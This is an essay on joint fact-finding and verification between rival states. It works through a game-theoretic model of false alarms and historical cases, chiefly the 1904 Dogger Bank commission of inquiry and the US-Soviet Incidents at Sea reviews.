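# Joint fact-finding and verification between rivals, and whether it survives a crisis

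## What joint fact-finding is, and why one incident can end it

Joint fact-finding is an inquiry in which the disputing parties agree on the questions, the evidence and the investigators, and take part themselves or through people they appoint. Mediators often use it in environmental disputes. The MIT Science Impact Collaborative, a research group that helped to develop the method, explains in *Joint Fact-Finding* that the parties to such disputes otherwise bring competing experts and data. With this method, they commission studies from experts they all trust and review the results together. They may still disagree afterwards because they want different things. Water Diplomacy, a blog on conflicts over water, also suggests the method for parties with a long history of mistrust.

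Rival states fit that description, and they were investigating incidents together long before the method had its present name. They have done so after naval clashes, shellings and suspected treaty breaches, usually because neither government believed the other's account. Verification, a related practice, means checking whether a party is doing what it agreed to do, and it goes on in quiet times as well. The two practices overlap when a monitor reports something suspicious and somebody has to find out what it was.

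A report of a violation or an attack may be a false alarm. But the state under suspicion often holds the records that would show what happened, and it has to open them to a rival just when the rival is angriest. If it refuses, or if the investigators cannot agree, the other side may decide that the arrangement is worthless and leave.

### Four questions about one incident

Suppose a patrol boat sinks after an explosion near a disputed border. Its government will want to know what happened, who did it, whether they meant to, and what they now owe.

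Each question needs its own kind of evidence. Divers and metallurgists can tell a mine from a torpedo. Establishing who caused an event, such as who laid the mine, is called attribution. It takes ship tracks, serial numbers or intercepted radio traffic, much of which intelligence services hold. Intent is harder still to establish, because the proof is in orders and in the memories of officers under the other side's command. Physical evidence can't settle what the culprit owes (an apology, money, a court-martial), because that is a matter of law and bargaining.

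States can agree to stop partway down this list, and they often have. The United Nations handbook on the peaceful settlement of disputes (1992) sets out the options. Under the Hague Convention of 1907, which set the classic rules for inquiry, a commission reports the facts and the parties decide what to do about them. The Law of the Sea Convention of 1982 offers a procedure whose findings of fact are conclusive unless the parties agree otherwise. Some commissions may also recommend a settlement, and in one early case the parties promised beforehand to accept the commission's recommendations. Human rights inquiries tend to cover the whole list. The United Nations human rights office describes commissions that gather and verify information, then recommend redress for victims and ways to hold perpetrators to account.

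There is a good argument for an inquiry that establishes what happened without assigning blame. A government can accept that a mine sank a boat much more easily than it can accept that its own navy laid the mine on purpose, so a narrow mandate gives the accused side less reason to walk out. But the injured side may get a careful report on the explosion and no finding about who was responsible. The Hague Convention recommended even factual inquiry only for disputes involving "neither honour nor essential interests", which leaves out many of the incidents that might start a war.

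### Who does the investigating

The forms of inquiry lie on a scale, according to how much of the work the rivals share and for how long.

Separate national inquiries are the least cooperative form of fact-finding. Each state examines its own evidence and publishes what it chooses. No state has to reveal its secrets, but the findings persuade few people on the other side.

In a neutral inquiry, outsiders do the work instead of the rivals. According to the handbook, two states can ask the UN Secretary-General to appoint just one representative to investigate. The rivals share the resulting report but may later dispute the investigators' neutrality.

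In an ad hoc joint inquiry, the parties set up a body to investigate one incident, appoint its members, and dissolve it after it reports. The 1907 Convention provides default rules. If the parties cannot agree on the members, each names two, and those four choose a fifth. Agents of both sides may attend whenever the commission examines a place, sittings are closed unless the parties agree to open them, and the parties split the costs equally. These arrangements make the findings harder to disown later, but the parties have to negotiate them in the middle of the dispute.

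A standing commission avoids that delay. It is a permanent body of the parties that meets on a schedule or on request to examine incidents and complaints. From 1913 the United States signed the Bryan treaties, which set up permanent commissions with several European and Latin American states. In a crisis, it matters a great deal whether one party can call on the commission alone. Some treaties allow this, while others require both parties to consent, which lets the accused side block an inquiry. Such bodies may also go unused. The UN General Assembly created a Panel for Inquiry and Conciliation in 1949, and by the time of the handbook, 43 years later, no state had ever called on it.

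The scale does not rank the forms by quality. Real bodies mix them, as when a joint commission has a neutral chairman. Some treaties on frontier disputes leave the inquiry to the two sides' own local border officials.

### What counts as surviving

A mechanism persists if it does its agreed work again after an incident that gave a party reason to stop. Four outcomes are possible:

- Uninterrupted: the work goes on through the crisis.
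- Suspended and resumed: the parties stop the work for a time and then take it up again.
- Replaced: the parties drop the mechanism and give the same work to a different one.
- Ended: nobody does the work any more.

Only the first two count as persistence. Replacement preserves the function but not the mechanism, which may be a good result but is little evidence that the original design was sound. To persist, a mechanism must also keep doing its work, so a commission whose members still meet but only read prepared statements to each other has not persisted. An ad hoc inquiry normally dissolves after its report, so the test is whether it finished the report after one of the parties had acquired a reason to leave.

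Critics of arms control have long argued that an agreement can last without succeeding. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American defence think tank, argues in an Occasional Paper that Washington tends to protect the process by leaving violations unanswered, and keeps observing agreements long after its opponents have stopped. On this view, a long-lived agreement may be a sign that violations are going unanswered. The warning is fair, since a mechanism can last simply because nobody dares to use it.

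### How false alarms end honest cooperation

A single incident can threaten an arrangement that both sides want to keep, and the best-known explanation comes from the economics of cartels. *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) examines how a cartel can police itself when demand is uncertain. Each firm sees the market price but not how much its partners sell. A low price may mean that a partner is secretly selling more than it promised, or merely that customers are buying less. So the firms deter cheating by threatening a price war if the price falls below a certain trigger.

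When the threat works, nobody cheats, so every price war results from bad luck. The firms still have to fight these wars, because if they ignored low prices whenever they felt sure nobody had cheated, cheating would become safe.

The same model can be applied to two rival states, with the price replaced by readings from national technical means, which are a state's own satellites, seismometers and other remote sensors. In this example, which uses invented numbers, both states choose each round whether to honour an agreement. Each gets a payoff of 3 a round while both cooperate and 1 a round after a breakdown. A state that cheats alone gets 5 in that round. The discount factor is 0.9, so a payoff in the next round counts for nine-tenths of the same payoff now. An alarm ends cooperation for good. It sounds in 5% of honest rounds and in 60% of rounds with cheating.

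Two honest states will then cooperate for 20 rounds on average (1 divided by 0.05) before a false alarm ends their cooperation. If they investigate each alarm together before acting on it, and clear 80% of the false ones, only 1% of honest rounds end in a breakdown and cooperation lasts 100 rounds on average.

The investigators will also make mistakes in the other direction and clear some real violations. How many can the arrangement bear? Call the chance that an honest round ends cooperation h, and the chance that a cheating round does so d. Let G stand for how much more continued cooperation is worth than a breakdown, counting all future rounds. Cooperation yields 2 more than breakdown in the current round, and with probability 1 − h the advantage carries over to the next one:

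G = 2 + 0.9(1 − h)G, and therefore G = 2 / (0.1 + 0.9h).

A state that cheats once gains 2 immediately, because it gets 5 instead of 3. In exchange it raises the risk of losing G from h to d. Cheating does not pay as long as

2 ≤ 0.9(d − h)G.

Putting in the value of G and tidying up gives

1 ≤ 0.9(1 + d − 2h).

If h is 1%, d must be at least about 13%. The table applies the condition to the alarm alone, to two inquiries of different quality, and to a lottery that dismisses three in four alarms regardless of the evidence.

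| What follows an alarm | h | d | Average length if both are honest | 0.9(1 + d − 2h) | Does cheating pay? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate breakdown | 5% | 60% | 20 rounds | 1.35 | No |
| An inquiry that clears 80% of false alarms and 30% of real violations | 1% | 42% | 100 rounds | 1.26 | No |
| An obstructed inquiry that clears 80% of both | 1% | 12% | 100 rounds | 0.99 | Yes |
| A lottery that lets off 75% of all alarms | 1.25% | 15% | 80 rounds | 1.01 | No, just |

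So an inquiry can wrongly clear three violations in ten and still provide plenty of deterrence. The arrangement fails when one side obstructs the investigators so thoroughly that they clear the guilty as often as the innocent. The 100 rounds in the table then don't apply, because there is no longer an incentive to be honest.

In this example, the lottery achieves most of the inquiry's gain by overlooking most alarms. Some experimental evidence supports this kind of patience. In *Slow to Anger and Fast to Forgive*, Fudenberg, Rand and Dreber had 384 people play a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting whatever the other does, though both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In the main version, a computer reversed one move in eight. The players saw what their partner had done but had no way to find out whether the partner had meant it.

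Where the payoffs could support cooperation, players went on cooperating in 63–77% of the rounds right after a partner's first defection, compared with 13–42% in similar games without errors. The strategies that earned most put up with a first defection, and many of them also tried to return to cooperation after punishing. The result seems solid, since the replication atlas kept by FORRT, a network for reproducible research, records one repeat of the experiment, in 2016, as successful. But the players were earning about $22 a session and didn't have to answer to generals or opposition parties, as national leaders do.

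Patience has a drawback, however. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti studied the best punishments for a cartel in 1986. In a later passage, reproduced in yyasuda's *green porter model and aps1986* (2010), Pearce explains that cartel members could punish more mildly and on a wider range of evidence, but would generally lose by it because the wider range separates good conduct from bad less well. In the table, the bare alarm is 12 times as likely to end a cheating round as an honest one. That ratio is also 12 with the lottery and the obstructed inquiry, but rises to 42 with the working inquiry.

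If the temptation grows, so that a lone cheat gets 7 instead of 5, the lottery in the table no longer deters cheating. A lottery that still did could let off no more than about half of the alarms, which would give roughly 40 rounds of cooperation. The working inquiry still deters cheating and still gives 100. Unlike plain forbearance, investigators make it possible to forgive the right alarms, which is most valuable when the stakes are high.

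A crisis can also make a government care less about the future. If it expects a war within the year, it has little reason to care about an agreement's tenth year. If the discount factor falls from 0.9 to 0.7, the right-hand side of the condition drops from 1.26 to 0.98 for the working inquiry, and cheating becomes worthwhile. For the bare alarm it would be 1.05, which is still enough to deter cheating. Clearing alarms therefore makes cooperation last longer in ordinary times but leaves less margin for deterring cheating in a crisis.

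### Access that reassures can also expose

In the example, the investigators worked for free, and no one lost anything by letting them in. Real investigators want access to bases, logs and people. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) builds a theory around what a side loses by granting such access.

In their model, one state may secretly arm and another wants to stop it. The first state can open itself to monitoring or stay closed. Monitoring raises the chance that it will be caught arming, but may also reveal weaknesses in its bases that would help the other state in a war. A deal therefore needs access wide enough that cheating would probably come to light (the transparency requirement) and narrow enough that the monitoring state would not do better by exploiting what it learns (the security requirement). If the least access that would reassure one side is more than the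 other can safely give, no deal is possible.

Coe and Vaynman prove that the two states could always find a deal without the second requirement, however strong the temptation to cheat. If access exposed nothing of military value, the suspected state could allow enough of it to make any cheating certain to be detected. In their account, arms control is rare because the access needed to relieve the fear of cheating is itself dangerous, not because of that fear alone.

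How dangerous an inspection is depends on what inspectors have to see and what else is kept nearby. There are few reactors and enrichment plants, and they are large and slow to operate, so inspectors can check a ban on making bomb material without seeing much else. Checking a ban on turning that material into weapons is more intrusive, because the work is small-scale and quick, looks like ordinary explosives testing, and could happen at any number of military bases.

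Coe and Vaynman's strongest evidence comes from Iraq between 1990 and 2003. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors. Almost all the obstructed visits involved Saddam Hussein's palaces or the security office that both hid the weapons programmes and protected him. The United States was trying to have him overthrown at the time, and captured recordings show him and his officials discussing whether inspections would endanger the regime. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that he had weapons to hide. Coe and Vaynman conclude that the 2003 war would not have happened without this trade-off between proving disarmament and protecting the regime. The evidence can't prove that, but the recordings are strong evidence that a state may obstruct inspectors even when it has no banned weapons to hide.

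This fills two gaps in the noisy-monitoring example. First, it explains why an inquiry might be badly obstructed. An innocent state may shut out investigators to protect unrelated secrets, which leaves the other side with no good way to respond. If it treats every refusal as proof of guilt, it brings back the false alarms that the inquiry was supposed to remove. If it excuses refusals, cheats will refuse too, and d will fall towards the level at which cheating is worthwhile.

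Access can also change the payoffs. Suppose that what the investigators see would tell their own state where to strike, raising its payoff after a breakdown from 1 to 2.5 a round. That state would then lose only half a point a round from a breakdown, and it would gain by cheating even with the working inquiry from the table in place. If its payoff after a breakdown rose above 3, it would prefer the agreement to collapse. The suspect can work this out too, so it has reason to refuse access.

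In their cartel model, Coe and Vaynman assume that a state that does not arm never sets off an alarm. They say in a footnote that a modest rate of false alarms would leave their results much the same, but that a higher rate would make deals harder to sustain, since a state might comply and be punished anyway. The higher rate seems more realistic for incidents, where the evidence is often poor and the first reports are often wrong.

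Negotiators have found ways to soften the trade-off. Under the treaty that abolished intermediate-range missiles in 1987, a sensor at a factory could show whether a departing missile was of the banned type without revealing the design of permitted missiles. *Revamping Nuclear Arms Control* (Acton, MacDonald and Vaddi, 2020) proposes something similar for American and Russian storage sites that are supposed to hold no nuclear warheads. The two governments would have to agree on which sites to inspect, and each inspection would last at most 12 hours. The hosts could cover any object they considered sensitive, and the inspectors could hold a radiation detector up to the cover, which would reveal little beyond whether nuclear material was present. The need for agreement is a weakness if the aim is to investigate an incident, because the host can refuse access to the site under suspicion.

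A third party can also help, if both sides trust it to report violations and keep quiet about everything else. Coe and Vaynman point out that this trust is easily lost, as when the United States reportedly used the UN inspections in Iraq for its own spying. But inspectors would lose a good deal if they were cut off from intelligence agencies altogether. *International Verification and Intelligence* (Acton 2014) observes that inspectors have the legitimacy to gain access to sites, while national intelligence agencies are better at finding out which sites to inspect. Acton wants the agencies to share more with inspectors, and accepts that sharing carries risks for both.

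Even a good procedure leaves some doubt, and somebody has to decide how much to tolerate. Daley (2026), in *Proving the Negative*, an essay on verifying limits on AI, recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union offered three on-site inspections a year under a nuclear test ban, while the United States asked for seven. Both figures were political judgements about how much uncertainty a government should accept, and neither came from a seismologist. Daley expects the same dispute over AI. He also expects a vicious cycle in which fear of spying narrows access, narrow access leaves doubt, and domestic opponents use that doubt to demand wider access, which revives the fear of spying. He proposes that the rivals test their monitoring methods together before their treaty positions harden, which might slow this cycle. He does not claim that joint testing would give either government a reason to want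 an agreement.

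## The Dogger Bank inquiry, 1904–1905

On the night of 21–22 October 1904, Russian battleships fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, and within a week Britain was ready to stop the Russian fleet by force. The two governments instead referred the incident to five admirals, who made up the first international commission of inquiry.

Russia was losing a war with Japan, and its Baltic Fleet was sailing to the Far East under Vice-Admiral Zinovy Rozhestvensky. His officers expected attacks, even in European waters, from torpedo boats, small fast craft that could sink a battleship. *Anglo-Russian Relations and the Dogger Bank Incident 1902-1905* (Smith, 1955) quotes an engineer with the fleet who wrote to his wife about Japanese mines, two mysterious balloons and panic on board.

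Joseph Choate, the American ambassador in London, forwarded the admirals' report reconstructing the night in *Ambassador Choate to the Secretary of State* (1905). A Russian transport, the Kamchatka, fell behind with engine trouble. At about eight in the evening its crew fired on a Swedish ship and other vessels, and at 8.45 its commander sent a wireless message that torpedo boats were attacking him on all sides. Rozhestvensky reckoned these boats could catch up with him at about one in the morning.

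Rozhestvensky's Russian ships came upon about thirty steam trawlers from Hull, fishing near the Dogger Bank. The trawlers' leader sent up a green rocket, a routine signal about which way to trawl. Russian lookouts then saw an unlit vessel nearly two nautical miles away and took it for a torpedo boat, and Rozhestvensky ordered his ships to fire. In ten to twelve minutes they sank one trawler, damaged five more, killed two men (three in some later accounts) and wounded six. They also hit one of their own cruisers, the Aurora, before steaming on without stopping.

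### How close it came to war

In Smith's account, based on the diplomatic papers, the Tsar sent his regrets on 25 October and his ambassador apologised the next day. Lord Lansdowne, the British foreign secretary, accepted the apology but told the ambassador it was not enough. The fleet was expected to call at Vigo, in Spain, and Lansdowne warned that if it sailed past, "we might find ourselves at war before the week was over".

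On 27 October he demanded that Russia hold its own inquiry at Vigo and leave the responsible officers and the witnesses there, that an independent international court establish the facts, and that Russia punish anyone the court found guilty. The same day the Admiralty told its commander at Gibraltar that he might have to stop the Russians, "by persuasion if possible, but by force if necessary". For this he had six battleships, four armoured cruisers and every available destroyer.

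The Russian foreign minister called the demand for trial and punishment humiliating. King Edward VII, who had wanted punishment at first, advised Lansdowne against pressing for it. On 28 October the Russian government proposed an international commission under the Hague Convention and held its fleet at Vigo.

Historians and institutions disagree about who deserves credit for this idea. The Permanent Court of Arbitration's *The Dogger Bank Case* names France, while The Conversation's *Churkin's promise* names Lansdowne. The papers in Smith's thesis suggest why the origin is hard to establish. Lansdowne had included such a court in his demands, the Russians offered it the next day as their own idea, and he then spoke of accepting a Russian proposal. Treating it as a Russian proposal probably helped, since the Tsar could make an offer much more easily than obey an ultimatum.

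### The Hague rules, and how the parties stretched them

The 1899 *Convention for the Pacific Settlement of International Disputes*, reproduced by the University of Minnesota, set out the rules for such commissions in six articles. The rules were five years old, and no government had yet used them. The parties to a dispute set up each commission by special agreement and gave it as much information as they thought possible. Its report stated facts and was not binding, as under the later 1907 rules. The signatories recommended an inquiry only where neither honour nor vital interests were at stake.

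A foreign navy had killed British subjects, so honour was plainly involved, and on a strict reading the dispute did not qualify for a commission of inquiry. The two governments still signed an agreement to hold one, in St Petersburg on 25 November, which Britain published in the Treaty Series as *Declaration between the United Kingdom and Russia* (1904). Its preamble is about questions of fact, but Article II required the commission to report on where responsibility lay and on the "degree of blame" attaching to anyone responsible.

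The two governments had fought over those words. According to Smith, the Russians first tried to strike out "responsibility", then objected to "blame" because the French *blâme* implied punishment. The British refused to change either word. The Russians gave in after adding a phrase that extended the question to the subjects of other countries, so that the article no longer seemed aimed at Russian officers alone.

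Lawyers still argue about whether a commission of inquiry should decide who was responsible. *International Commissions of Inquiry and the North Sea Incident* argues that those who want commissions to stick to fact-finding have misunderstood the Hague tradition, since the early commissions helped establish that an international body could make such judgements. The 1904 agreement supports that view, though it shows only what two governments wanted in one emergency.

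### Five admirals in Paris

Britain and Russia each appointed one admiral, Sir Lewis Beaumont and Feodor Dubasov. At their request, France chose Ernest Fournier, who presided, and the United States chose Charles Davis. These four were to agree on a fifth, and if they could not, the Emperor of Austria would choose. The fifth member was Hermann von Spaun of the Austro-Hungarian navy. Decisions needed a simple majority, so neither Britain nor Russia could block a finding alone, and each needed the votes of two of the other three admirals to win one. France had ties to both sides, since it was Russia's ally and had settled its own colonial quarrels with Britain in April 1904.

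Each side also sent a legal assessor to advise the admirals and an agent to represent it. The hearings opened on 19 January 1905 and, according to The Conversation, looked like a criminal trial, with each side cross-examining the other's witnesses and experts. The witnesses included Hull fishermen and four Russian officers. The Archives Hub's *Keyes Papers. Vol. lxxx. The North Sea Incident* records that Roger Keyes of British naval intelligence was also a witness. Rozhestvensky, still on his way to fight the Japanese, did not testify, so the commissioners had to rely on his written report.

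Both sides agreed that the Russians had fired, but they disputed what the Russians had fired at. Rozhestvensky maintained that two torpedo boats without lights had steamed at his leading ship, and that the trawlers had seemed to be helping them. British witnesses testified that the trawlers had carried their proper lights. It also emerged that an earlier Russian division had turned a searchlight on the same fishing fleet, seen that it was harmless and gone past.

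To prove that no torpedo boats had been at the Dogger Bank, the British had to account for every country's boats. According to a press cable in the National Library of New Zealand, they argued in closing that France, Germany, Denmark, the Netherlands, Sweden and Norway, among others, had formally denied having any there. These denials were not conclusive, because a government that had secretly helped Japan would also have denied it. The damage to the Aurora was harder to dismiss, because it suggested that the Russians had been shooting at each other.

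The Russian agents summed up on 14 February, according to the National Library of New Zealand's *North Sea Commission*. They argued that the circumstances justified a commander in firing, and that Rozhestvensky was therefore not responsible for the harm his shells did to the trawlers. Their government deplored the injuries and was prepared to pay for them, so compensation was no longer at issue and Russia was defending its admiral's judgement.

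### What the report found, and how it was worded

Fournier presented the report on 25 February, at the final sitting (the Permanent Court of Arbitration dates it to the 26th). The commissioners recorded point by point which findings were unanimous.

| Point | Finding | Support |
|---|---|---|
| The trawlers | They committed no hostile act | All five |
| Torpedo boats | There were none among the trawlers or near them | Majority |
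| Opening fire | Not justifiable; Rozhestvensky was responsible | Majority |
| Firing to starboard | Longer than necessary, even on the Russian version | Majority |
| Firing to port | Too little information to explain why it went on | Left open |
| The admiral's standing orders | Not excessive in time of war | Majority |
| His treatment of trawlers he had recognised | He did everything he could to spare them | All five |
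| Steaming on afterwards | The danger was uncertain enough to excuse it | All five |
| Not alerting nearby countries that the trawlers needed help | Regrettable | Majority |

Dubasov recorded his dissent in the text, saying he was convinced that suspicious vessels with hostile intent had provoked the fire. The commissioners suggested, only as a supposition, that the Russians had mistaken their own ships for the enemy, and admitted that they could not tell what the ships had been firing at. Later accounts are less cautious, and The Conversation treats the theory as something the commissioners decided.

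In their last paragraph the commissioners declared that none of this cast "any discredit upon the military qualities or the humanity" of Rozhestvensky or his men. This was consistent with their finding that he had shelled fishermen without justification. He had faced warnings he could not check, a false report from the Kamchatka and a badly timed rocket. On their account he made a bad mistake that a competent and decent officer might have made, and was still responsible for it. The English translation never uses the word "blame", over which the governments had haggled. The commissioners wrote that they had made the question of responsibility sufficiently clear by giving the prevailing opinion on each point, and they left readers to judge the degree of blame.

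A cable in Papers Past's *The Russian Outrage* collects the London newspapers' comments on the report. The Daily Express called it political rather than judicial. The Chronicle said England had won on the facts and Russia on the conclusions, while the Daily Mail said the tone amounted to a condemnation. The Spectator (1905) praised the admirals for assigning responsibility correctly while giving full weight to the excuses.

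Did the wording make the report acceptable? Russia paid Britain £65,000 on 9 March, less than two weeks later, which is sometimes taken as proof that it did. The payment shows very little, however, because Russia had promised to compensate the fishermen whatever the commission decided. (Nor did the commission award the money, as the Permanent Court of Arbitration's *Fact-finding / Commissions of Inquiry* implies. Its report does not mention compensation.)

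The report's gentle wording probably did help, and the better evidence for this is that it let Russia avoid punishing its admiral. In October, Russia's ambassador had agreed to a public statement that Russia would try and adequately punish anyone the tribunal found guilty. The report gave Britain its finding that there were no torpedo boats, but it called nobody guilty, and its last paragraph cleared the admiral's character in terms that would have made a court-martial awkward to demand. The agreement also required all five commissioners to sign, which was easier for Dubasov because the text included his dissent and ended with that paragraph.

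### The Maine, where each side investigated alone

Spain and the United States had handled an earlier naval disaster very differently. In February 1898 the American battleship Maine blew up in the harbour of Havana, in Spanish-ruled Cuba, killing more than 250 men. Spain proposed a joint inquiry, but the United States refused, and each country held its own. The American naval court concluded that a mine outside the hull had set off the ship's magazines, though it could not establish who was responsible. The Spanish investigators concluded that the explosion had started inside the ship. They pointed out that nobody had reported a column of water or dead fish, which they would have expected from a mine.

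Neither report persuaded the other side, and by the end of April the two countries were at war. In 1976 a study led by the American admiral Hyman Rickover concluded that the Spanish had probably been right and that a coal bunker fire was the likely cause.

A joint commission would not necessarily have prevented the war, because the United States and Spain were already deep in a quarrel over Cuba that an accident finding would not have settled. The cause of the Maine explosion was also much harder to establish than the cause of the Dogger Bank incident, where the Russians admitted firing. But the comparison does show how little two separate inquiries could do. Each country received the answer that suited it, and no procedure required either set of experts to answer questions from the other.

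### Did both governments simply want peace?

The obvious objection to treating the Dogger Bank inquiry as a success is that neither government wanted a war. Smith's own thesis contains plenty of evidence for this. British ministers had been seeking an understanding with Russia for years, and the King had told a Russian diplomat in April 1904 that he hoped for one. Russia was in no position to fight a second naval enemy. France, which needed both countries, was working hard to calm them. Lebow (1978) gives the objection more general support in *Accidentes y crisis*, arguing that genuine accidents very rarely grow into international crises.

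I think the objection is mostly right, but it leaves out the last week of October.

By 26 October Russia had apologised and promised to look after the victims, but Lansdowne still would not let the fleet go. He needed an independent judgement to show an angry public, and the Russians would not submit their officers to a British one. Both governments wanted a way out, but neither could accept the other's offer. The commission was a solution acceptable to both, though nothing in the record rules out another.

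The danger eased once the two sides had agreed to hold an inquiry, about four months before anyone read its findings. The agreement gave tempers time to cool, and the report then had to avoid restarting the quarrel.

### After the commission dissolved

Russia stayed in the commission to the end, even though it heard its account contradicted in front of the world's press and could see that it might be outvoted. But this was a mild test of whether joint fact-finding survives a crisis, because the crisis came before the commission existed and no new incident interrupted the hearings.

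The commission set a precedent but, unlike the later American and Soviet arrangements for treaty compliance, left no permanent body. When the Hague powers met again in 1907, they expanded the six articles on inquiry to twenty-eight, mostly on procedure. According to The Conversation, the Russian delegation also tried to remove the rule restricting inquiries to fact-finding, but the other delegates blocked the change because they feared it would lay the groundwork for an international criminal court.

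Few governments used the new rules. The Permanent Court of Arbitration counts only five such commissions since 1899, including the Dogger Bank inquiry. WorldCourts' *International Commissions of Inquiry* lists four reports, all concerning ships.

One later inquiry was on the Tubantia, a Dutch steamer that sank in March 1916, when the Netherlands was neutral. The International Commission of Inquiry (1922) reported almost six years later, well after the war had ended. It attributed the sinking to a torpedo from a German submarine, but left open whether the commander had attacked the ship knowingly or by mistake. The last inquiry was on the Red Crusader, a British trawler that a warship from Denmark, a NATO ally of Britain, arrested and fired on off the Faroe Islands in 1961. That commission took about four months.

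These later cases support a modest version of the objection, because governments used the Hague procedure after a war had ended or with a friendly state, and hardly ever when they were close to fighting. An article in The Conversation proposed reviving the Dogger Bank model for Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a missile destroyed over eastern Ukraine in 2014, killing 298 people, but the states concerned never set up such a commission. Inquiries into the use of force are now often created outside the Hague procedure. *Commissions of Inquiry and the Jus ad Bellum* describes a series created by the UN Security Council, the Secretary-General and the Human Rights Council. Russia appointed a member of the Dogger Bank commission in 1904, but a state under suspicion does not normally appoint a member to these UN inquiries, so it has less reason to accept their findings.

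## Naval incident reviews between the United States and its rivals

The Dogger Bank commission investigated one disaster and then dissolved. The United States has had a standing arrangement since 1972 with the Soviet Union, and later Russia, for naval officers to meet each year and review the past year's dangerous encounters. It has had a looser arrangement with China since 1998. The Soviet reviews continued through some of the worst years of the Cold War, but there is no public sign of a review with Russia since May 2021. China suspended its arrangement in August 2022, returned to it in April 2024, and hosted the latest meeting in November 2026.

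Under both arrangements, the officers argue about whether a manoeuvre was dangerous and how to stop it happening again. They usually know which ship or aircraft was involved, so attribution is rarely a problem. Unlike the admirals in Paris, they do not vote or publish findings.

### Collisions, close passes and the rules of 1972

During the 1960s American and Soviet crews harassed each other all over the world. Captains steered at each other to see who would turn first, pilots buzzed ships, and gunners aimed at passing vessels in mock attacks. In May 1968 a Soviet bomber crashed into the Norwegian Sea after several close passes of the American carrier Essex, killing its whole crew. Soviet warships also collided with the destroyer Walker in the Sea of Japan as it tried to keep them from disrupting another carrier's flight operations. Pedrozo (2012), a retired US Navy captain and lawyer, recounts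 both cases in *The U.S.-China Incidents at Sea Agreement*. He credits the 1972 US-Soviet agreement with all but ending such behaviour, but he opposes a similar one with China.

The two governments began negotiating in 1971. *Moskau*, a report published that year in Die Zeit, describes eleven days of brisk talks in Moscow, in which both sides expressly recognised each navy's freedom to manoeuvre on the high seas and to watch the other. Surveillance would therefore continue, but more safely. John Warner, the US Navy secretary, and Admiral Sergei Gorshkov signed the Incidents at Sea Agreement (INCSEA) on 25 May 1972.

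Its rules are mostly good seamanship. Ships must keep well clear of each other and must not obstruct a formation or a ship launching aircraft. A ship shadowing another must stay far enough away to avoid the risk of collision. Crews may not simulate attacks, launch objects towards passing ships or light up their bridges, and pilots may not perform aerobatics over them. Each side must also give advance warning of actions on the high seas that could endanger others.

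The agreement does not say how many metres "well clear" is. The Soviet negotiators wanted fixed distances, but the Americans refused, probably because a fixed distance would have made it easier to push surveillance ships away. Russians still complain about this. The U.S. Naval Institute reported in 2018 that the head of the Russian parliament's defence committee, himself an admiral, had objected in 2016 that the agreement did not say how close ships could come. A fixed distance would have made violations easier to prove. Without one, officers have to judge each case, and these judgments take up most of the annual review.

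### What happens at a review

Complaints first go through naval attachés, the naval officers posted to each country's embassy in the other's capital. The US Navy reports incidents to the Soviet (now Russian) attaché in Washington, and the other navy reports them to the American attaché in Moscow. Once a year, delegations led by admirals meet in alternating capitals to review the incidents one at a time, using ships' logs, photographs and film.

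Sharing this evidence carries little risk, and it largely avoids Coe and Vaynman's trade-off between reassurance and exposure. A photograph of a Soviet frigate taken from an American deck reveals almost nothing about American bases, and nobody at a review needs to board the other side's ships.

Vice Admiral J.P. Weinel, who led the American delegation at the first review in May 1973, deliberately kept it that way. According to Winkler's *Trust Began with a Lie*, Weinel told his officers to "take no interest whatsoever in any kinds of secrets", and to admit to themselves that the Russians could be right. The lie in the title was a joke Weinel made after an airline lost the Soviet delegation's luggage. He told the delegation's leader that the Americans hadn't finished searching it, and the Soviet admiral went round Washington praising his honesty. The review led to a protocol that extended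 the agreement's protection to merchant ships.

Complaints have changed behaviour on both sides. Winkler's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary IncSea Celebrations* quotes John Lehman, Ronald Reagan's navy secretary, who said in 1983 that when the Americans raised a pattern of harassment at a review, "those practices stopped". Lehman added that the Americans had changed how their aircraft joined up with Soviet bombers after the Soviets objected. Either navy might have found it harder to accept a finding of fault than a request to fly differently.

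### Did incidents become rarer?

The agreement almost certainly reduced incidents, but the numbers usually cited are weak evidence. Pedrozo writes that incidents fell from 100 a year to 40 within two years of the agreement. He takes this from an article by another retired officer, Rear Admiral Eric McVadon, and not from a navy's own records.

A 1971 report in Die Zeit counted just over 100 collisions or incidents since 1945, or about four a year. Both counts could be right if the lower one covers only collisions and serious near misses, while the higher one includes every low pass and aimed gun. But a fall from 100 to 40 means little unless both figures use the same definition. The agreement may also have encouraged crews to report more by giving them a channel for complaints, in which case the real fall was steeper. Relations between the two governments were already improving in 1972, so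 the agreement may not explain the whole fall.

Winkler, who wrote his doctoral dissertation on the agreement, says only that incidents dropped substantially in its first decade. Better evidence comes from the Arab-Israeli war in the autumn of 1973, when nearly 150 American and Soviet warships gathered in the eastern Mediterranean. Pedrozo reports that the two navies had no serious incidents there and partly credits the agreement.

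### Fewer dinners, same meetings

The Soviet Union invaded Afghanistan in December 1979. The following April the US Navy sent the landing ship Harlan County to watch Soviet anti-submarine exercises in the Barents Sea, and accused Soviet ships and aircraft of breaking the agreement six times in eight days. Navy officials protested to the Soviet attaché in Washington, but two more incidents followed that month. The annual review was due in Moscow on 12 May.

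According to Winkler, the Americans came close to calling off the review. Civilian officials at the Pentagon had already considered postponing it over Afghanistan, or moving it to Vienna. Now Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the navy, was considering a delay too, and Vice Admiral Sylvester Foley recommended that the Pentagon approve a 90-day delay if Hayward wanted one. M.J. Cifrino, a Pentagon legal adviser, argued against it. If the Americans put off the meeting, he said, the Soviets could accuse them of breaching the agreement and insist on negotiating a new one. Besides, the review existed so that the navies could complain about incidents like these.

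Cifrino won, and the delegation flew to Moscow. It turned down the lavish entertainment outside the capital. This annoyed its hosts, who kept pointing out that the Soviet Navy had not invaded Afghanistan. The talks remained cordial, but the hospitality stayed spartan under Reagan. Soviet visitors had toured New York and Newport in 1979, but in 1981 they saw the Smithsonian and a home and garden store in Virginia.

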